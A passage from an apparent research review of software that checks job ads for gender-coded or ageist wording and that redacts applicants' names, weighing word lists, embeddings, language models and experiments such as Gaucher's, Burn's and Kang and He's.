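Some of the divergence comes from how words are matched. FührMINT looks for its stems anywhere inside a word, so "leit" (from "leiten", to lead) also matches "Gleitzeit" (flexitime). One of its five most common masculine words is "Führerschein" (driving licence). Across all the ads, it flagged 25,858 different words, many of them misspellings, while 100W flagged 2,249.

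The results also depend on which words a list includes. FührMINT finds an average of 7.4 feminine words per ad, compared with 3.8 for BetterAds and 2.7 for 100W. The masculine counts are much closer, at 3.7, 4.2 and 2.6 respectively. The feminine word FührMINT finds most often is "Team", and a list that counts it as feminine will rate many ads feminine because most employers use the word.

The cut-off for neutral may matter as much as either. On a scale from 0 to 1, 100W rates an ad neutral only if it scores between 0.85 and 0.9, while the neutral point for the other tools is in the middle. 100W also rates an ad with no coded words as masculine. Mihaljević and colleagues rescored every ad with one formula, the difference between the feminine and masculine counts divided by their sum, with zero as neutral. Every ad that 100W had rated neutral and half of those it had rated masculine became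 feminine. That would raise its feminine share from about 16% to about 59% with the same word list.

The tools do better on groups of ads. FührMINT, BetterAds and 100W all give health, care and social services one of the highest shares of feminine verdicts, and all three rate ads for leadership posts masculine more often than other ads. The gap is largest for FührMINT, at 40.7% against 7.5%, partly because its masculine list contains the stems of both common German verbs for leading, and the researchers chose comparison ads that had no management terms. BetterAds and FührMINT disagree on computing ads. BetterAds rates 86% of them masculine, one of its highest figures, while FührMINT rates 75% of them feminine, which is above its own average. Any of the three tools would probably be adequate for comparing nursing ads with construction ads, but one verdict on one ad gives a recruiter much less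 evidence.

### Why there is no answer key

Mihaljević and colleagues couldn't say which of the four tools is right, because nobody has a collection of job ads for which researchers have measured, under real conditions, how much each ad deters women.

A standard test of whether an ad's wording changes who applies would be hard to build. A researcher would have to publish the same job in several wordings, record who saw each version and who applied, and repeat this for enough jobs to separate the effect of wording from the effects of pay, place and the employer's reputation. The results for engineers might not hold for nurses. Many employers also lack records of applicants' gender, for the same legal reasons that make word lists attractive. BetterAds' maker reports its own test on 50 ads from three employers, which is far too few to serve as a standard for everyone else.

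Asking people to label whole ads as masculine or feminine would be easier, but it would measure only perception, and the labelers would disagree with each other. Much of the psychological research behind the lists comes from experiments with white college students, whose impressions may not match those of a 50-year-old electrician or a recent immigrant.

Even perfect knowledge of each word wouldn't tell us how to score a whole ad. Mihaljević and colleagues know of no research supporting the common assumption that a feminine word cancels a masculine one, and they suggest testing what happens when an ad repeats the same masculine word several times. Words that aren't on a list may not be neutral either, since nobody has tested most of them.

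### Competitive salaries and competitive people

*Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements* (Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash, 2024) contrasts a sentence asking for a competitive team member with one offering competitive pay. The stem "compet-" matches both sentences.

Most ads have so few matches that one such error can change the result. An ad with three matches on each side counts as neutral, but if one of the masculine matches comes from "competitive salary", the ad should count as leaning feminine. An exception for "competitive" followed by "salary", "pay" or "remuneration" would handle the most common cases, but "strong", "lead" and "support" would each need their own exceptions. BetterAds and 100W use more general methods to tell word senses apart, including embeddings. Mihaljević and colleagues judged their matches more plausible than FührMINT's, but couldn't measure the improvement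 without an answer key.

Dikshit and colleagues tried to get past single words altogether. They gathered 6,031 ads for academic posts in science and engineering and labelled them by two methods. One was the usual count of masculine and feminine words from the list by Gaucher and colleagues. The other went as follows:

1. They replaced the names of universities and job titles with standard markers, so that ads wouldn't group together just because they came from the same place.
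2. They split each ad into sentences and dropped those that mentioned technical subjects or skills.
3. They turned each sentence into an embedding that reflected its meaning.
4. They used k-means, a procedure that groups nearby points, to sort the sentences into three clusters.
5. They averaged the sentence vectors in each ad and sorted the whole ads in the same way.

K-means produces unlabeled clusters, so Dikshit and colleagues named them by the share of Gaucher's masculine-coded and feminine-coded words in each. The cluster they named "agentic" had 5.4% masculine-coded words and 1.3% feminine-coded words, while the one they named "communal" had 1.6% and 3.8%. They named the cluster in between "balanced".

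| Method | Agentic | Balanced | Communal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting listed words | 59.1% | 16.1% | 24.8% |
| Sentence embeddings | 20.9% | 79.0% | 0.04% |

The communal figure in the bottom row amounts to two or three ads. The totals are so far apart that the two methods can have given the same label to at most 37% of the ads. Averaging probably explains some of the difference, since a few agentic sentences barely change the average for a long ad of mostly plain ones.

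The table can't show that the word list was wrong, or that the embeddings are more accurate, because the list supplied the names of the clusters. No human reader labelled any of the ads. Dikshit and colleagues also give no result for their own pair of "competitive" sentences, which would have directly tested the problem they set out to solve.

The clusters provide some evidence that Gaucher's words aren't scattered at random, because sentences with similar meanings tend to contain the same kind of word. But the sentences may be similar in topic. The examples from the communal cluster include a notice about a gender equality award and an offer to discuss flexible working, while those from the agentic cluster list personal qualities such as "organized" and "flexible". The method may therefore have separated the equal-opportunities paragraph from the list of requirements, rather than feminine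 language from masculine. The clusters also overlap a good deal, as Dikshit and colleagues acknowledge.

### Language models and coded wording

A large language model processes the whole sentence, so it should rarely mistake "competitive salary" for coded wording. It may still be no better than a list at detecting coded wording in general, and recent studies that use both were not designed to test this.

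*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had language models act as recruiters and judge how well jobs suited different candidates. Agentic wording in an ad worked against women, and the effect came mainly from the body of the ad rather than the job title. When the models acted as job seekers instead, gender made almost no difference. The models have thus learned to associate agentic words with men, but whether the association shows depends on the task, so they are a doubtful substitute for human readers. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used the word categories in LIWC to help explain which gender a model recommended for a job, but didn't test either the dictionary or the model as a detector.

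Leininger and colleagues applied the German agentic and communal lists from the FührMINT project to resumes that language models had written for men and women, and found no broad difference between the men's and women's resumes. The counts can't show whether the models wrote about men and women in the same way or differed in words that the lists don't contain.

### How often software misses a name

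Names are much easier to test because people can agree on which words are names. A researcher puts known names into a text, runs the software and counts how many are still visible. *Recall* is the share of names the software finds, the *miss rate* is the share it fails to find, and *precision* is the share of its deletions that were names.

A gazetteer can only find the names it contains. In *Identifying author heritage using surname data*, a list of popular Russian surnames found 30.6% of the Russian surnames in a test set, while a rule based on typical Russian word forms found 84.4%. That study aimed to identify Russian researchers, not redact their names, but a redaction list of popular surnames would leave the same gap. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* is closer to the hiring case. With only general lists of names and places, the program found 83% of the identifying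 details in medical notes, and more than a quarter of its deletions were mistakes. It did better when it also had the names of the hospital's own patients and staff. An employer that searches for each applicant's known name has a similar advantage but can still miss nicknames, which were a major source of misses in *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*.

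Name recognisers can find names that aren't on any list, but they don't find all names equally well. Mishra, He and Belli (2020) found in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* that nearly all the models they tried were most accurate on White names. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three products that companies use to mask personal data. They put thousands of names into 32 sentences from customer service chats. For one comparison, they matched Asian and White first names by how common they are in the United States, so that rarity couldn't explain any difference between the two groups.

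| Miss rate | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names matched for frequency: Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| First names matched for frequency: White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| First names of New York children: Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| First names of New York children: White | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |
| Full names in Congress: Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
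| Full names in Congress: White and other | 12.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

The pattern isn't uniform, since in another frequency-matched set Amazon's product did best on Black names and worst on Hispanic ones. Full names are easier to find than first names alone, which helps with resumes, but the test included only 16 Asian and Pacific Islander members of Congress.

Part of the problem is that some names are also ordinary words. Mansfield and colleagues found a miss rate of 42% for first names with another meaning in English and 24% for the rest. The hardest Asian names were nearly all two letters long, such as "My", "In" and "So". Other software also has trouble with short names. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, a program found 94% of longer names in reports of drug side effects but only 75% of those with three letters or fewer.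 Length and double meanings don't explain all the misses. Among names of the same length, Mansfield and colleagues still found more misses for Asian names than for White ones, and the software missed "Egypt", a Black name in their data, more often than "Georgia", a White one.

Simple rules can work more evenly across ethnic groups but less accurately. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine programs on 16,000 hospital notes with inserted names. On average, the programs found rare White names more often than more common Asian ones. Philter, which works by rules, showed almost no difference between ethnic groups. But it missed about a fifth of all names, and more than three quarters of what it deleted wasn't a name, so it would also remove many other words from a resume. The best performer, a machine-learning program called flair, found 97% of the names and had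 only a small ethnic gap, which shows that a program can be both accurate and fairly even across groups.

### Newer models

Large language models do far better on common names than on names that look like something else. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, company, disease, mineral or bacterium, such as "Albanir", a rare Brazilian name close to "Albania". They put the names into short passages that would make sense with either a person or a thing. GPT-5 found 97% of popular American names but 72% of the ambiguous ones. The passages were deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a selection of names that models often got wrong. The top of a resume gives a program many more clues than these passages do. The models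 tested are also no longer current, and recall generally rose from one generation to the next.

The best recent test on real documents comes from criminal justice. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police reports with race, names and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, ran several programs on 1,067 police narratives and counted how many still contained at least one name:

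| Program | Narratives with a missed name |
|---|---|
| Their own 2019 tool (search patterns and name recognition) | 95.5% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| Their current tool, using GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

These figures look worse than the earlier miss rates because a whole narrative counts as a failure if even one name is missed. A program that missed 2% of names at random would miss at least one name in a 50-name report about 64% of the time. Most resumes contain far fewer names. The 2019 tool was also tested without the adjustments for each police department that it was designed to have. Walia and colleagues acknowledge that the 2.1% figure may be too low because they had used the same narratives to improve their tool.

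They then distinguished whether a program follows the redaction rule from whether the rule achieves its purpose. They estimated that a model given one White and one non-White arrestee from the same county could tell which was which 82% of the time from the full narratives, and still 70% of the time if every redaction the law requires had been made perfectly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

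### What a missed name means for the applicant

When a tool misses a name on a resume, the recruiter sees the signal that the employer meant to hide, but only for some applicants. This differs from most privacy work, where a missed name exposes someone's identity.

If 100 White and 100 Asian applicants applied for a job, and Google's product missed their names at the rates found for matched first names, the recruiter would see the names of about 19 White applicants and 51 Asian ones. Nearly three quarters of the visible names would be Asian. A recruiter biased against Asian applicants could still act on that bias about half the time, while most of the White applicants, who had the least to fear from showing their names, would have theirs hidden. A masked name would also hint at the applicant's race, since 62% of the masked resumes would belong to White applicants. At the lower miss rates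 for full names, the product would miss far fewer names, but nearly two thirds of the visible ones would still be Asian.

De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn in OpenAI's own documentation, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, that the program may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, and initials. They advise extra caution in human resources and recommend that users first test the program on their own kind of text.

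Further training can help, depending on the names in the training data. Xiao and colleagues retrained spaCy, a widely used recogniser, on medical notes containing names from many groups, and its recall rose from 62% to 95%. When they used only popular names, recall reached 74% and the gap between ethnic groups more than tripled.

An employer can run this kind of test without asking any applicant about ethnicity. It can insert names into a few dozen old resumes, using public lists that show which groups use each name most, and count how many names the software misses for each group. There is no equally simple test for coded words in job ads, because someone would first have to establish which words put people off.

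## Experiments with job ads written by researchers

To find out which words put people off, researchers can write two versions of the same ad and randomly assign each reader to one, so that the wording should account for any difference in how readers respond. Gaucher and colleagues, whose word list Gender Decoder is based on, ran a series of these experiments after counting words in real ads.

### Masculine words in real ads

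They collected 493 ads from two Canadian job sites for 11 occupations, ranging from plumber (1% women) to administrative assistant (97%). Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text in ads for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% in ads for female-dominated ones. The gap is 0.4 standard deviations, but it amounts to less than one word in a 300-word ad. Feminine words made up 0.57% and 0.67%, respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

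A second sample of 3,640 ads for student work placements at the University of Waterloo showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Ads aimed at male-dominated faculties such as engineering had 1.12% masculine words, and ads aimed at the arts, health and environmental studies had 0.91%. The share of feminine words was almost identical in the two groups.

Gaucher and colleagues use this asymmetry to choose between two explanations. If employers were simply describing the kind of person they are used to seeing in a job, ads for nurses should contain extra feminine words, just as ads for electricians contain extra masculine ones. They prefer social dominance theory, which holds that institutions tend to protect the dominant group's position and requires only the difference in masculine words. The lack of a significant difference in feminine words is weak support for this choice, since feminine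 words in the job-site sample did become rarer as the share of men in an occupation rose, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

An employer cannot learn from either theory whether the words matter to job seekers, but an older pair of experiments had shown that more explicit signals do. In 1973, Sandra Bem and Daryl Bem found that women were more interested in jobs such as telephone lineman when the ad mentioned both sexes than when it mentioned only men, and most interested when it was addressed to women.

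### The same job in two versions

For their experiments, Gaucher and colleagues wrote ads of 70 to 115 words for an engineer, a plumber, a nurse, an administrative assistant, a retail sales manager and a real estate agent. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each ad. One masculine version described a hospital as "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", while the feminine version described it as "committed to provide top quality health care".

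In the first experiment, 43 psychology students read all six ads, three in each version, and estimated the percentage of women in each job and company. Their estimates were about six percentage points lower for the masculine versions. This held for nurses as well as engineers, and the students' gender made no clear difference.

Other students then rated how appealing they found the jobs by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I think I could enjoy this job".

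| Experiment | Readers | Masculine version (1–7) | Feminine version (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ads each | 63 women | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| Six ads each | 33 men | 4.61 | 4.22 |
| One real estate ad each | 118 women | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| Six ads each, later sample | 36 women | 3.89 | 4.31 |

Women preferred the feminine version each time. The gap was about 0.25 standard deviations in the first row and 0.4 in the third. These effects are small to moderate, and the samples are too small to estimate them precisely. For the real estate ad, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.9 points, so the true effect could be trivial or quite large.

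When the researchers asked students in the main experiments what had influenced their answers, none mentioned the wording. An employer that surveys applicants about its ads is therefore unlikely to learn of any problem with the wording.

However, the two versions differed in more than tone. The feminine real estate ad promised to "help nurture and develop your sales talents" and offered an "excellent" compensation package, while the package in the masculine ad was "competitive". The feminine ad for an administrative assistant mentioned work/life balance, while the masculine one mentioned salaries and financial independence. Some women may have preferred the better-sounding offer. That can't be the whole explanation, since the men in the table leaned the other way, but the real estate experiment included no men, so the same check isn't possible there.

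The experiments also had no neutral version of the ads. The masculine ads averaged 8.4% masculine words and no feminine ones, and the feminine ads were close to the reverse. Women's ratings could differ because masculine words put them off, because feminine words attracted them, or both. The experiments don't favor either explanation, so they don't show whether a checker should delete masculine words like "competitive", add feminine words like "supportive", or do both.

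### Belonging and skill

Gaucher and colleagues think masculine wording leads women to expect that they won't belong. Students rated statements such as "I could fit in well at this company". In the experiment with 96 students, women's average rating was 3.98 for masculine ads and 4.31 for feminine ones.

The real estate experiment was designed to separate two possible explanations for women's response to masculine ads: that they expect not to belong, and that they think they lack the skills. Women who read the masculine ad again expected to belong less (3.71 against 4.09), but they were about as confident that they could do the job (4.89 against 4.99). In the later sample of 73 students, which included the 36 women in the table, wording also made no difference to how much skill or training the students thought the jobs required.

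The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. On a standardised scale, masculine wording lowered the appeal of the real estate job by 0.21. Belonging accounted for 0.13 of this, and skill for almost none. The 95% interval for the belonging path was 0.01 to 0.24, which barely excludes zero.

A larger sample would narrow that interval but wouldn't fix another weakness. The women were randomly assigned an ad to read, but not a level of expected belonging, and each answered both sets of questions in one sitting. Someone who disliked the sound of the job for an unrelated reason would probably also say that she wouldn't fit in. The finding that the wording didn't change women's confidence in their ability is more solid, because it doesn't depend on such a model.

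### Did men respond less?

The table suggests that wording affected men about as much as women, although the published article describes men as only slightly affected. In the experiment that included both sexes, men's ratings moved by 0.39 points and women's by 0.34. The men's difference was not significant (p = 0.07), largely because there were about half as many men as women. When the same students ranked the six jobs, women placed the masculine ads half a rank lower on average and men placed them half a rank higher.

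The 37 men in the later sample showed no significant effect, so the question is open. In *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, Gaucher (2010) made the stronger claim that men preferred the masculine ads.

If feminine wording puts men off about as much as it attracts women, rewording an ad will raise women's share of applicants partly because fewer men apply. An employer looking only at that share couldn't tell whether the whole increase came from more women applying.

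Gaucher and colleagues also warn that a reworded ad might bring in more women but make some of them less likely to be hired. Earlier research had found that describing a management job in feminine terms can lead evaluators to expect warmth and to mark down women who come across as assertive. Gaucher and colleagues advise studying the whole hiring process before making strong recommendations, but people have built checkers anyway.

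### Eight words in a hundred

About 1% of the words in real ads are masculine, compared with over 8% in the experimental ones. Gaucher and colleagues defend the higher percentage by pointing out that a few real ads reach 8%, and that job seekers may read dozens or hundreds of ads, so weak signals could add up to a strong one.

No participant in these experiments read 50 mildly masculine ads, so the second argument is a guess. Even if it is right and the effect builds up over 50 ads, an employer that rewrites one of them removes only about a fiftieth of the effect. If each ad works separately and the effect shrinks in proportion to the number of coded words, deleting all the masculine words from an average ad would raise its appeal to women by at most 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. The true relationship may not be proportional, but sellers of a checker that changes one or two words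 can't claim the effect of changing eight.

The raters were introductory psychology students, and the jobs did not exist. A student who gave a plumbing job 4.2 instead of 4.5 probably would not have applied either way. Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure behaviour. They suggest that serious job seekers could be more alert to wording, or less alert if they are applying for everything in their field.

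Their own later sample comes closest to a replication, with an effect on women of about the same size. The evidence from other researchers is weaker. Castilla and Rho supplemented their job-board data with an online experiment and found that gendered wording had little practical effect on willingness to apply.

### What a person is and what a person does

Word lists built from stems ignore grammar. "Support-" matches both "you are supportive" and "you support your colleagues", although the first describes character and the second work. Born and Taris (2010), in *The impact of the wording of employment advertisements*, tested whether the difference matters. They drew on the linguistic category model, a theory in social psychology that ranks words from concrete (verbs for actions) to abstract (adjectives for character).

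Students read job ads whose ideal candidate had typically masculine or typically feminine characteristics, worded either as nouns and adjectives or as behaviour. Women were less attracted to the masculine profile than to the feminine one when the ads used nouns and adjectives, but not when they described behaviour. If this is right, an employer could keep a masculine requirement and remove most of its deterrent effect by wording it as behaviour.

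The follow-up evidence is mixed. In *When Job Ads Turn You Down*, Wille and Derous (2017) studied meta-stereotypes, which are people's beliefs about how outsiders see their group. In a pilot test, women thought that men see women as emotional, which they resented, and as extraverted, which they didn't mind. The researchers then wrote ads that asked for calm people or for extraverted people, using either adjectives ("You are calm") or verbs ("You keep calm in stressful situations").

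In the first experiment, 218 women in the last year of a master's degree at a Belgian university rated the jobs on a five-point scale. Those who read ads asking for calm rated the jobs 3.39 on average, compared with 3.62 for ads asking for extraversion. Ads worded with verbs scored slightly higher than ads worded with adjectives, at 3.55 against 3.45. Wille and Derous had predicted from the theory that verbs would help more with the sensitive trait than with the harmless one, but the results didn't show this. The choice of trait had a larger effect than the wording, though both effects were small.

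In the second experiment, 183 students, 105 of them women, read two ads for the same job and chose which to apply for. Both ads asked for calm applicants, one using adjectives and the other using verbs. Wille and Derous gave the students a personality questionnaire and counted the less emotional half as qualified.

| | Qualified share of women choosing the ad | Qualified share of men choosing the ad | Ratio |
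|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 31% | 78% | 0.40 |
| Verbs | 41% | 76% | 0.54 |

Wille and Derous conclude that adjectives deter qualified women. Both ratios are far below the four-fifths mark, but wording can't be the main reason, because far fewer women than men counted as qualified whichever ad they chose. Everyone also had to pick one of the two ads, so nobody could decide against applying. The difference between the two ratios is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03) but would fall just short of significance in the usual two-sided test. Wille and Derous say that a stricter calculation, with all qualified students as the base, gave much the same result.

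Wille and Derous's *Getting the Words Right* (2017) applies the approach to ethnic minorities and reports that the wording of requirements can also affect their decisions to apply. The sensitive traits probably differ between groups. An applicant who believes that employers see people of his background as unreliable may hesitate over an ad for "dependable" staff. Gaucher and colleagues list "dependable" as a feminine word, so a recruiter might add it to make an ad more appealing to women without realizing that it could deter other applicants.

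Tools that swap single words can't turn "You are calm" into "You keep calm in stressful situations", because that means rewriting the sentence. They may also misclassify the requirement. Another adjective in the Belgian ads translates as "emotionally stable", and "emotionally" matches the stem "emotiona-", which Gaucher and colleagues list as feminine. A checker using their list would count this requirement in the ad's favour, even though women dislike it.

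### Ageist phrases and the employers who use them

The research on age is stronger because it involves real employers and real job seekers. In an earlier experiment, David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent over 40,000 invented applications to more than 13,000 real job postings, varying the applicant's age. Employers called back 18.7% of applicants under 40 and 13.8% of those around 50 or 65.

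The researchers had also kept the ads. Burn, Button and colleagues (2020) used them in *Older Workers Need Not Apply?* to test whether an ad's wording predicts how its employer treats older applicants. They took age stereotypes, such as poorer health or trouble with technology, from research in industrial psychology and used word embeddings to measure how close each phrase in an ad was to each stereotype. Employers who discriminated tended to use phrases close to the stereotypes. For instance, some employers whose ads stressed physical ability or technology discriminated against older men.

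This correlation doesn't show that the phrases cause anything, but it does complicate the case for deleting them. A phrase that marks out employers who reject older people helps older job seekers save time by applying elsewhere. Software that removes the phrase would take away this warning without removing the employer.

### Posting the ads for real

In *Help Really Wanted?*, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) tested whether such phrases keep older people from applying. They posted ads for invented jobs on a real job board in 14 American cities. The jobs were for administrative assistants, shop staff and security guards, all common occupations for older workers. Each ad contained three sentences that the researchers could change, one each about communication, physical ability and technology.

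A neutral ad for an administrative assistant asked for someone to "enter bills and keep track of invoices". The ageist version replaced this with "You must be able to lift 40 pounds". The researchers used the embedding method to choose phrases that were noticeably but not extremely close to a stereotype, at about the 75th percentile of phrases in real ads. A more blatant version used expressions that AARP, an American organisation for older people, had identified as ageist. It asked for "a fit and energetic person" who was "a digital native".

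In all, 2,646 people applied. The researchers estimated the applicants' ages from the year they left school or started their first job, and rejected them by email within a day so that they wouldn't keep waiting for an answer.

| Version of the ad | Change in applicants' average age | Change in share over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication phrase only | −2.7 years | −7.5 points |
| Physical phrase only | −1.9 years | −8.3 points |
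| Technology phrase only | −1.9 years | −4.1 points |
| All three phrases | −2.5 years | −11.7 points |
| Three AARP phrases | −4.6 years | −15.6 points |

All the changes are in the same direction. The single-phrase results are unreliable, and when the researchers tested each phrase separately, none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The results for three phrases are much more reliable. The ageist ads also received fewer applications from younger people, but the proportional fall among older people was about twice as large.

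The figures in the table give every ad equal weight, although the number of applicants ranged from 23 in Salt Lake City to 643 in New York. On this basis, the share of applicants over 40 fell by an average of 9.4 points across all the ageist versions. Giving every applicant equal weight instead yields a fall of 4.4 points, from 20.0% to 15.6%, which is less than half as large but still more than a fifth of the older applicants' share.

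Burn and colleagues found that the proportion of resumes that gave no clue to age was about the same for every version of the ad. This suggests that the pattern did not arise because applicants hid their age when an ad looked ageist.

It is harder to rule out that people were responding to the job itself, since lifting 40 pounds is a real demand and a different one from entering bills. Burn and colleagues argue that most of the missing applicants were between 40 and 60, too young for a general decline in ability, and that the resumes they received showed no drop in relevant skills with age. They are persuasive about software and communication skills, but less so about physical ability, because resumes rarely mention problems like a bad back.

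*Stereotypes of older workers and perceived ageism in job ads* (2023) reports how an online panel rated the phrases for bias against people over 50. The panel saw the physical and technology phrases as more biased than the neutral ones, but not the communication phrase, which asked administrative assistants for "good communication and teamwork". Yet in the posted ads, the communication phrase had as large an effect on applicants' average age as any single phrase. This may be chance. If it isn't, asking people which phrases sound ageist will miss some that deter older applicants, and teamwork, which some gender checkers count as feminine and welcoming, may be less welcoming to people over 40.

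A word list could easily catch "digital native" and "energetic", which had the largest effect, and an employer loses little by dropping them. An adviser at AARP has also warned employers about "high energy" and "super fun". The subtler phrases had a smaller effect. If the job does involve lifting, deleting "lift 40 pounds" has the same drawback as deleting "frequent trips".

### Where the missing applicants went

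The posted ads avoid the main weakness of the student experiments because people actually applied. They still show only who applied to one ad. An older job seeker who skipped it may have applied to another, in which case the ad changed only where that person applied. Burn and colleagues doubt that this happens much. The median city had 123 current ads for the same kind of job, a quarter of the city and job combinations had 39 or fewer, and many of those ads would contain similar phrases. But the researchers didn't follow anyone from one ad to another, so they don't know how many applied elsewhere.

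They do roughly estimate how the wording could affect hiring, treating every callback as a job. With neither ageist wording nor discrimination, 20.0% of the people hired would be over 40. Ageist wording alone would reduce this to 16.3%, and discrimination alone, at the callback rates from the earlier experiment, would reduce it to 15.6%. Together they would reduce it to 12.6%.

On the same figures, an employer that used a checker to remove the ageist phrases but still called back older applicants at the lower rate would go from 12.6% to 15.6%, which closes about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap depends on how the employer handles applications.

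## Experiments that reworded employers' real job ads

Burn and colleagues drew real applicants with ads for jobs that didn't exist. An employer can run a similar test on an ad for a real vacancy, and a job board can do so for hundreds of employers at once. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers ran three such tests, at a Canadian investment firm, on a Latin American job board and on a German job board.

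### Trait words and grammatical gender

The three tests used two kinds of edit. At the investment firm, the researchers neutralised trait words such as "entrepreneurial". On the two job boards, they changed grammatical gender. For example, a Spanish ad for an engineer used "ingeniera/o" instead of the masculine "ingeniero". This second edit doesn't change the requirements, so a gender-fair ad can still list competitiveness and dominance among them.

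A word list like Gender Decoder's can be used to replace trait words, but gender-fair wording requires a table of job titles and endings. Success with one edit is weak evidence that the other will work. In English, gender-fair edits are mostly limited to replacing pronouns and titles like "salesman".

*What Job Would You Apply To?* (2026) tested neutral skill descriptions and gender-inclusive word endings separately. In five Latin American countries, 5,679 people chose between pairs of ads for the same job. Describing masculine-coded skills in neutral terms raised the chance that someone would pick an ad by about 40 percentage points, for men as well as women. Gender-inclusive endings raised it by 43 points among women, and men showed no sign of backlash. Leaving the skills out made ads less attractive to everyone, so tools that delete words without replacing them may make ads less appealing.

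Effects this large are unlikely in real job searches. When two ads describe the same job, a slight preference is enough to decide between them, but a real applicant also weighs pay, location and the employer. Men and women responded about equally to neutral skill words, so using them might attract more applicants without raising the share who are women.

### One posting at an investment firm

Sonia Kang and Joyce He, who study organisations at the University of Toronto and UCLA, wanted to replace masculine words with neutral ones. Like Gaucher and colleagues, they worried that feminine wording could backfire on some women. Their studies include a neutral version, which Gaucher's experiments lacked. Kang and He summarise the results in *A fair hiring hack* (2025).

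Kang and He began with 576 ads from a large Canadian company and the 32,834 people who applied to them between September 2015 and January 2017. Just over half of the applicants had stated their gender, and Kang and He inferred the rest from first names. They also scored how typically male each name was, and counted the masculine words in each ad using LIWC and an established dictionary. Among both men and women, applicants with more typically male names were more likely to apply to ads with more masculine wording. The ads were for different jobs, so these correlations can't show that the wording caused the difference. The popularity of names also varies with age and ethnicity, so the score may partly measure those traits.

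The main test used the ad for one entry-level job at a large investment firm, which reposted it about once a month. In January 2019, the firm switched to a version with fewer masculine words. For example, "passion for capital markets" became "interest in capital markets", and the new ad included the phrase "motivation to achieve results". Masculine words fell from 1.52% to 0.6% of the text, while feminine words rose from 0.61% to 0.89%. The dictionary lacked "entrepreneurial", "drive results" and "passion for capital markets", so Kang and He had to add them by hand. The firm's HR staff checked that the new wording described the same job.

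Kang and He report that the proportion of women among applicants rose at once by "approximately four per cent" and was still higher ten months later. This could mean four percentage points or 4% of the earlier proportion, which would be only about 0.8 points. The size of the sample makes the first reading much more likely. In all, 3,503 people applied over 50 months, of whom Kang and He classed 19.3% as women. If applications arrived evenly, about 2,800 came before the change and 700 after it, so the standard error of the difference is roughly:

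√(0.193 × 0.807 × (1/2,800 + 1/700)) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

A rise of 0.8 points would be too small to distinguish from random variation. A rise of four points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 7.3 points, even if the months differed in no other way. With around 70 applicants a month, four points is about three more women a month.

Other things may well have changed in early 2019, and the firm had no second posting with the old wording for comparison. A recruiter might have visited a different university, for example, or a competitor might have stopped hiring. A slow trend towards more women in finance is a poor explanation because the rise was sudden and lasted, but a one-off change that coincided with the new ad could have produced the same jump. A single posting also can't show how other edits would work for other jobs.

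Inferring gender from names is a smaller problem. Kang and He couldn't classify 15.4% of applicants, and women's measured share would rise if that group shrank. But women made up about 23% of the applicants they could classify, so the unclassified share would have had to fall by about 17 points to raise women's share by four points. Random errors in classifying names would tend to hide a real effect.

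The size of the result is also a reason for caution, because the change in masculine wording amounts to about three words in a 300-word ad. Gaucher and colleagues got only small to moderate effects from changing about eight words in every hundred, and Castilla and Rho, in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, found little practical effect.

### Who preferred the neutral version

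Kang and He then randomly assigned 790 people to read the old or new version of the ad, with an invented company name. Random assignment avoids the before-and-after problem, but the experiment measures only stated interest. Readers of the new version pictured a less masculine ideal candidate but not a more feminine one, which is roughly what Kang and He intended.

The effect on the job's appeal depended on how strongly people identified with their gender. Kang and He focused on people who had worked in male-dominated industries. Women who identified strongly with their gender found the reworded ad more appealing and said they were more likely to apply, while women who identified weakly showed no difference. Among men, those who identified weakly preferred the reworded ad, apparently because they expected to fit in better, and those who identified strongly had no preference.

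Kang and He predicted the pattern for men but not for women, so the second finding needs to be tested again. If both findings are right, counting the men and women who apply will miss part of the wording's effect. For example, a finance firm that rewords its ad could attract a different kind of man without changing the number of men who apply.

### Gender-fair wording on a Spanish-language job board

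*Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023; last revised February 2026) reports an experiment on Get on Board, a job board for technology workers in Latin America, where women hold about 7% of tech jobs. Between April and November 2020, the job board randomly assigned each of the 2,535 ads employers submitted to either its usual editing or an extra edit for gender-fair wording.

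The board's staff avoided masculine nouns where they could. "Los candidatos que cumplan con los requisitos deberán enviar su CV" (candidates who meet the requirements should send their CV) became "Envíe su CV si cumple con los requisitos" (send your CV if you meet the requirements). When a gendered noun was unavoidable, they gave both forms, feminine first. Employers could refuse the edit, but only two of the 1,242 did. Applicants didn't know about the experiment and would have assumed that the employer had chosen the wording.

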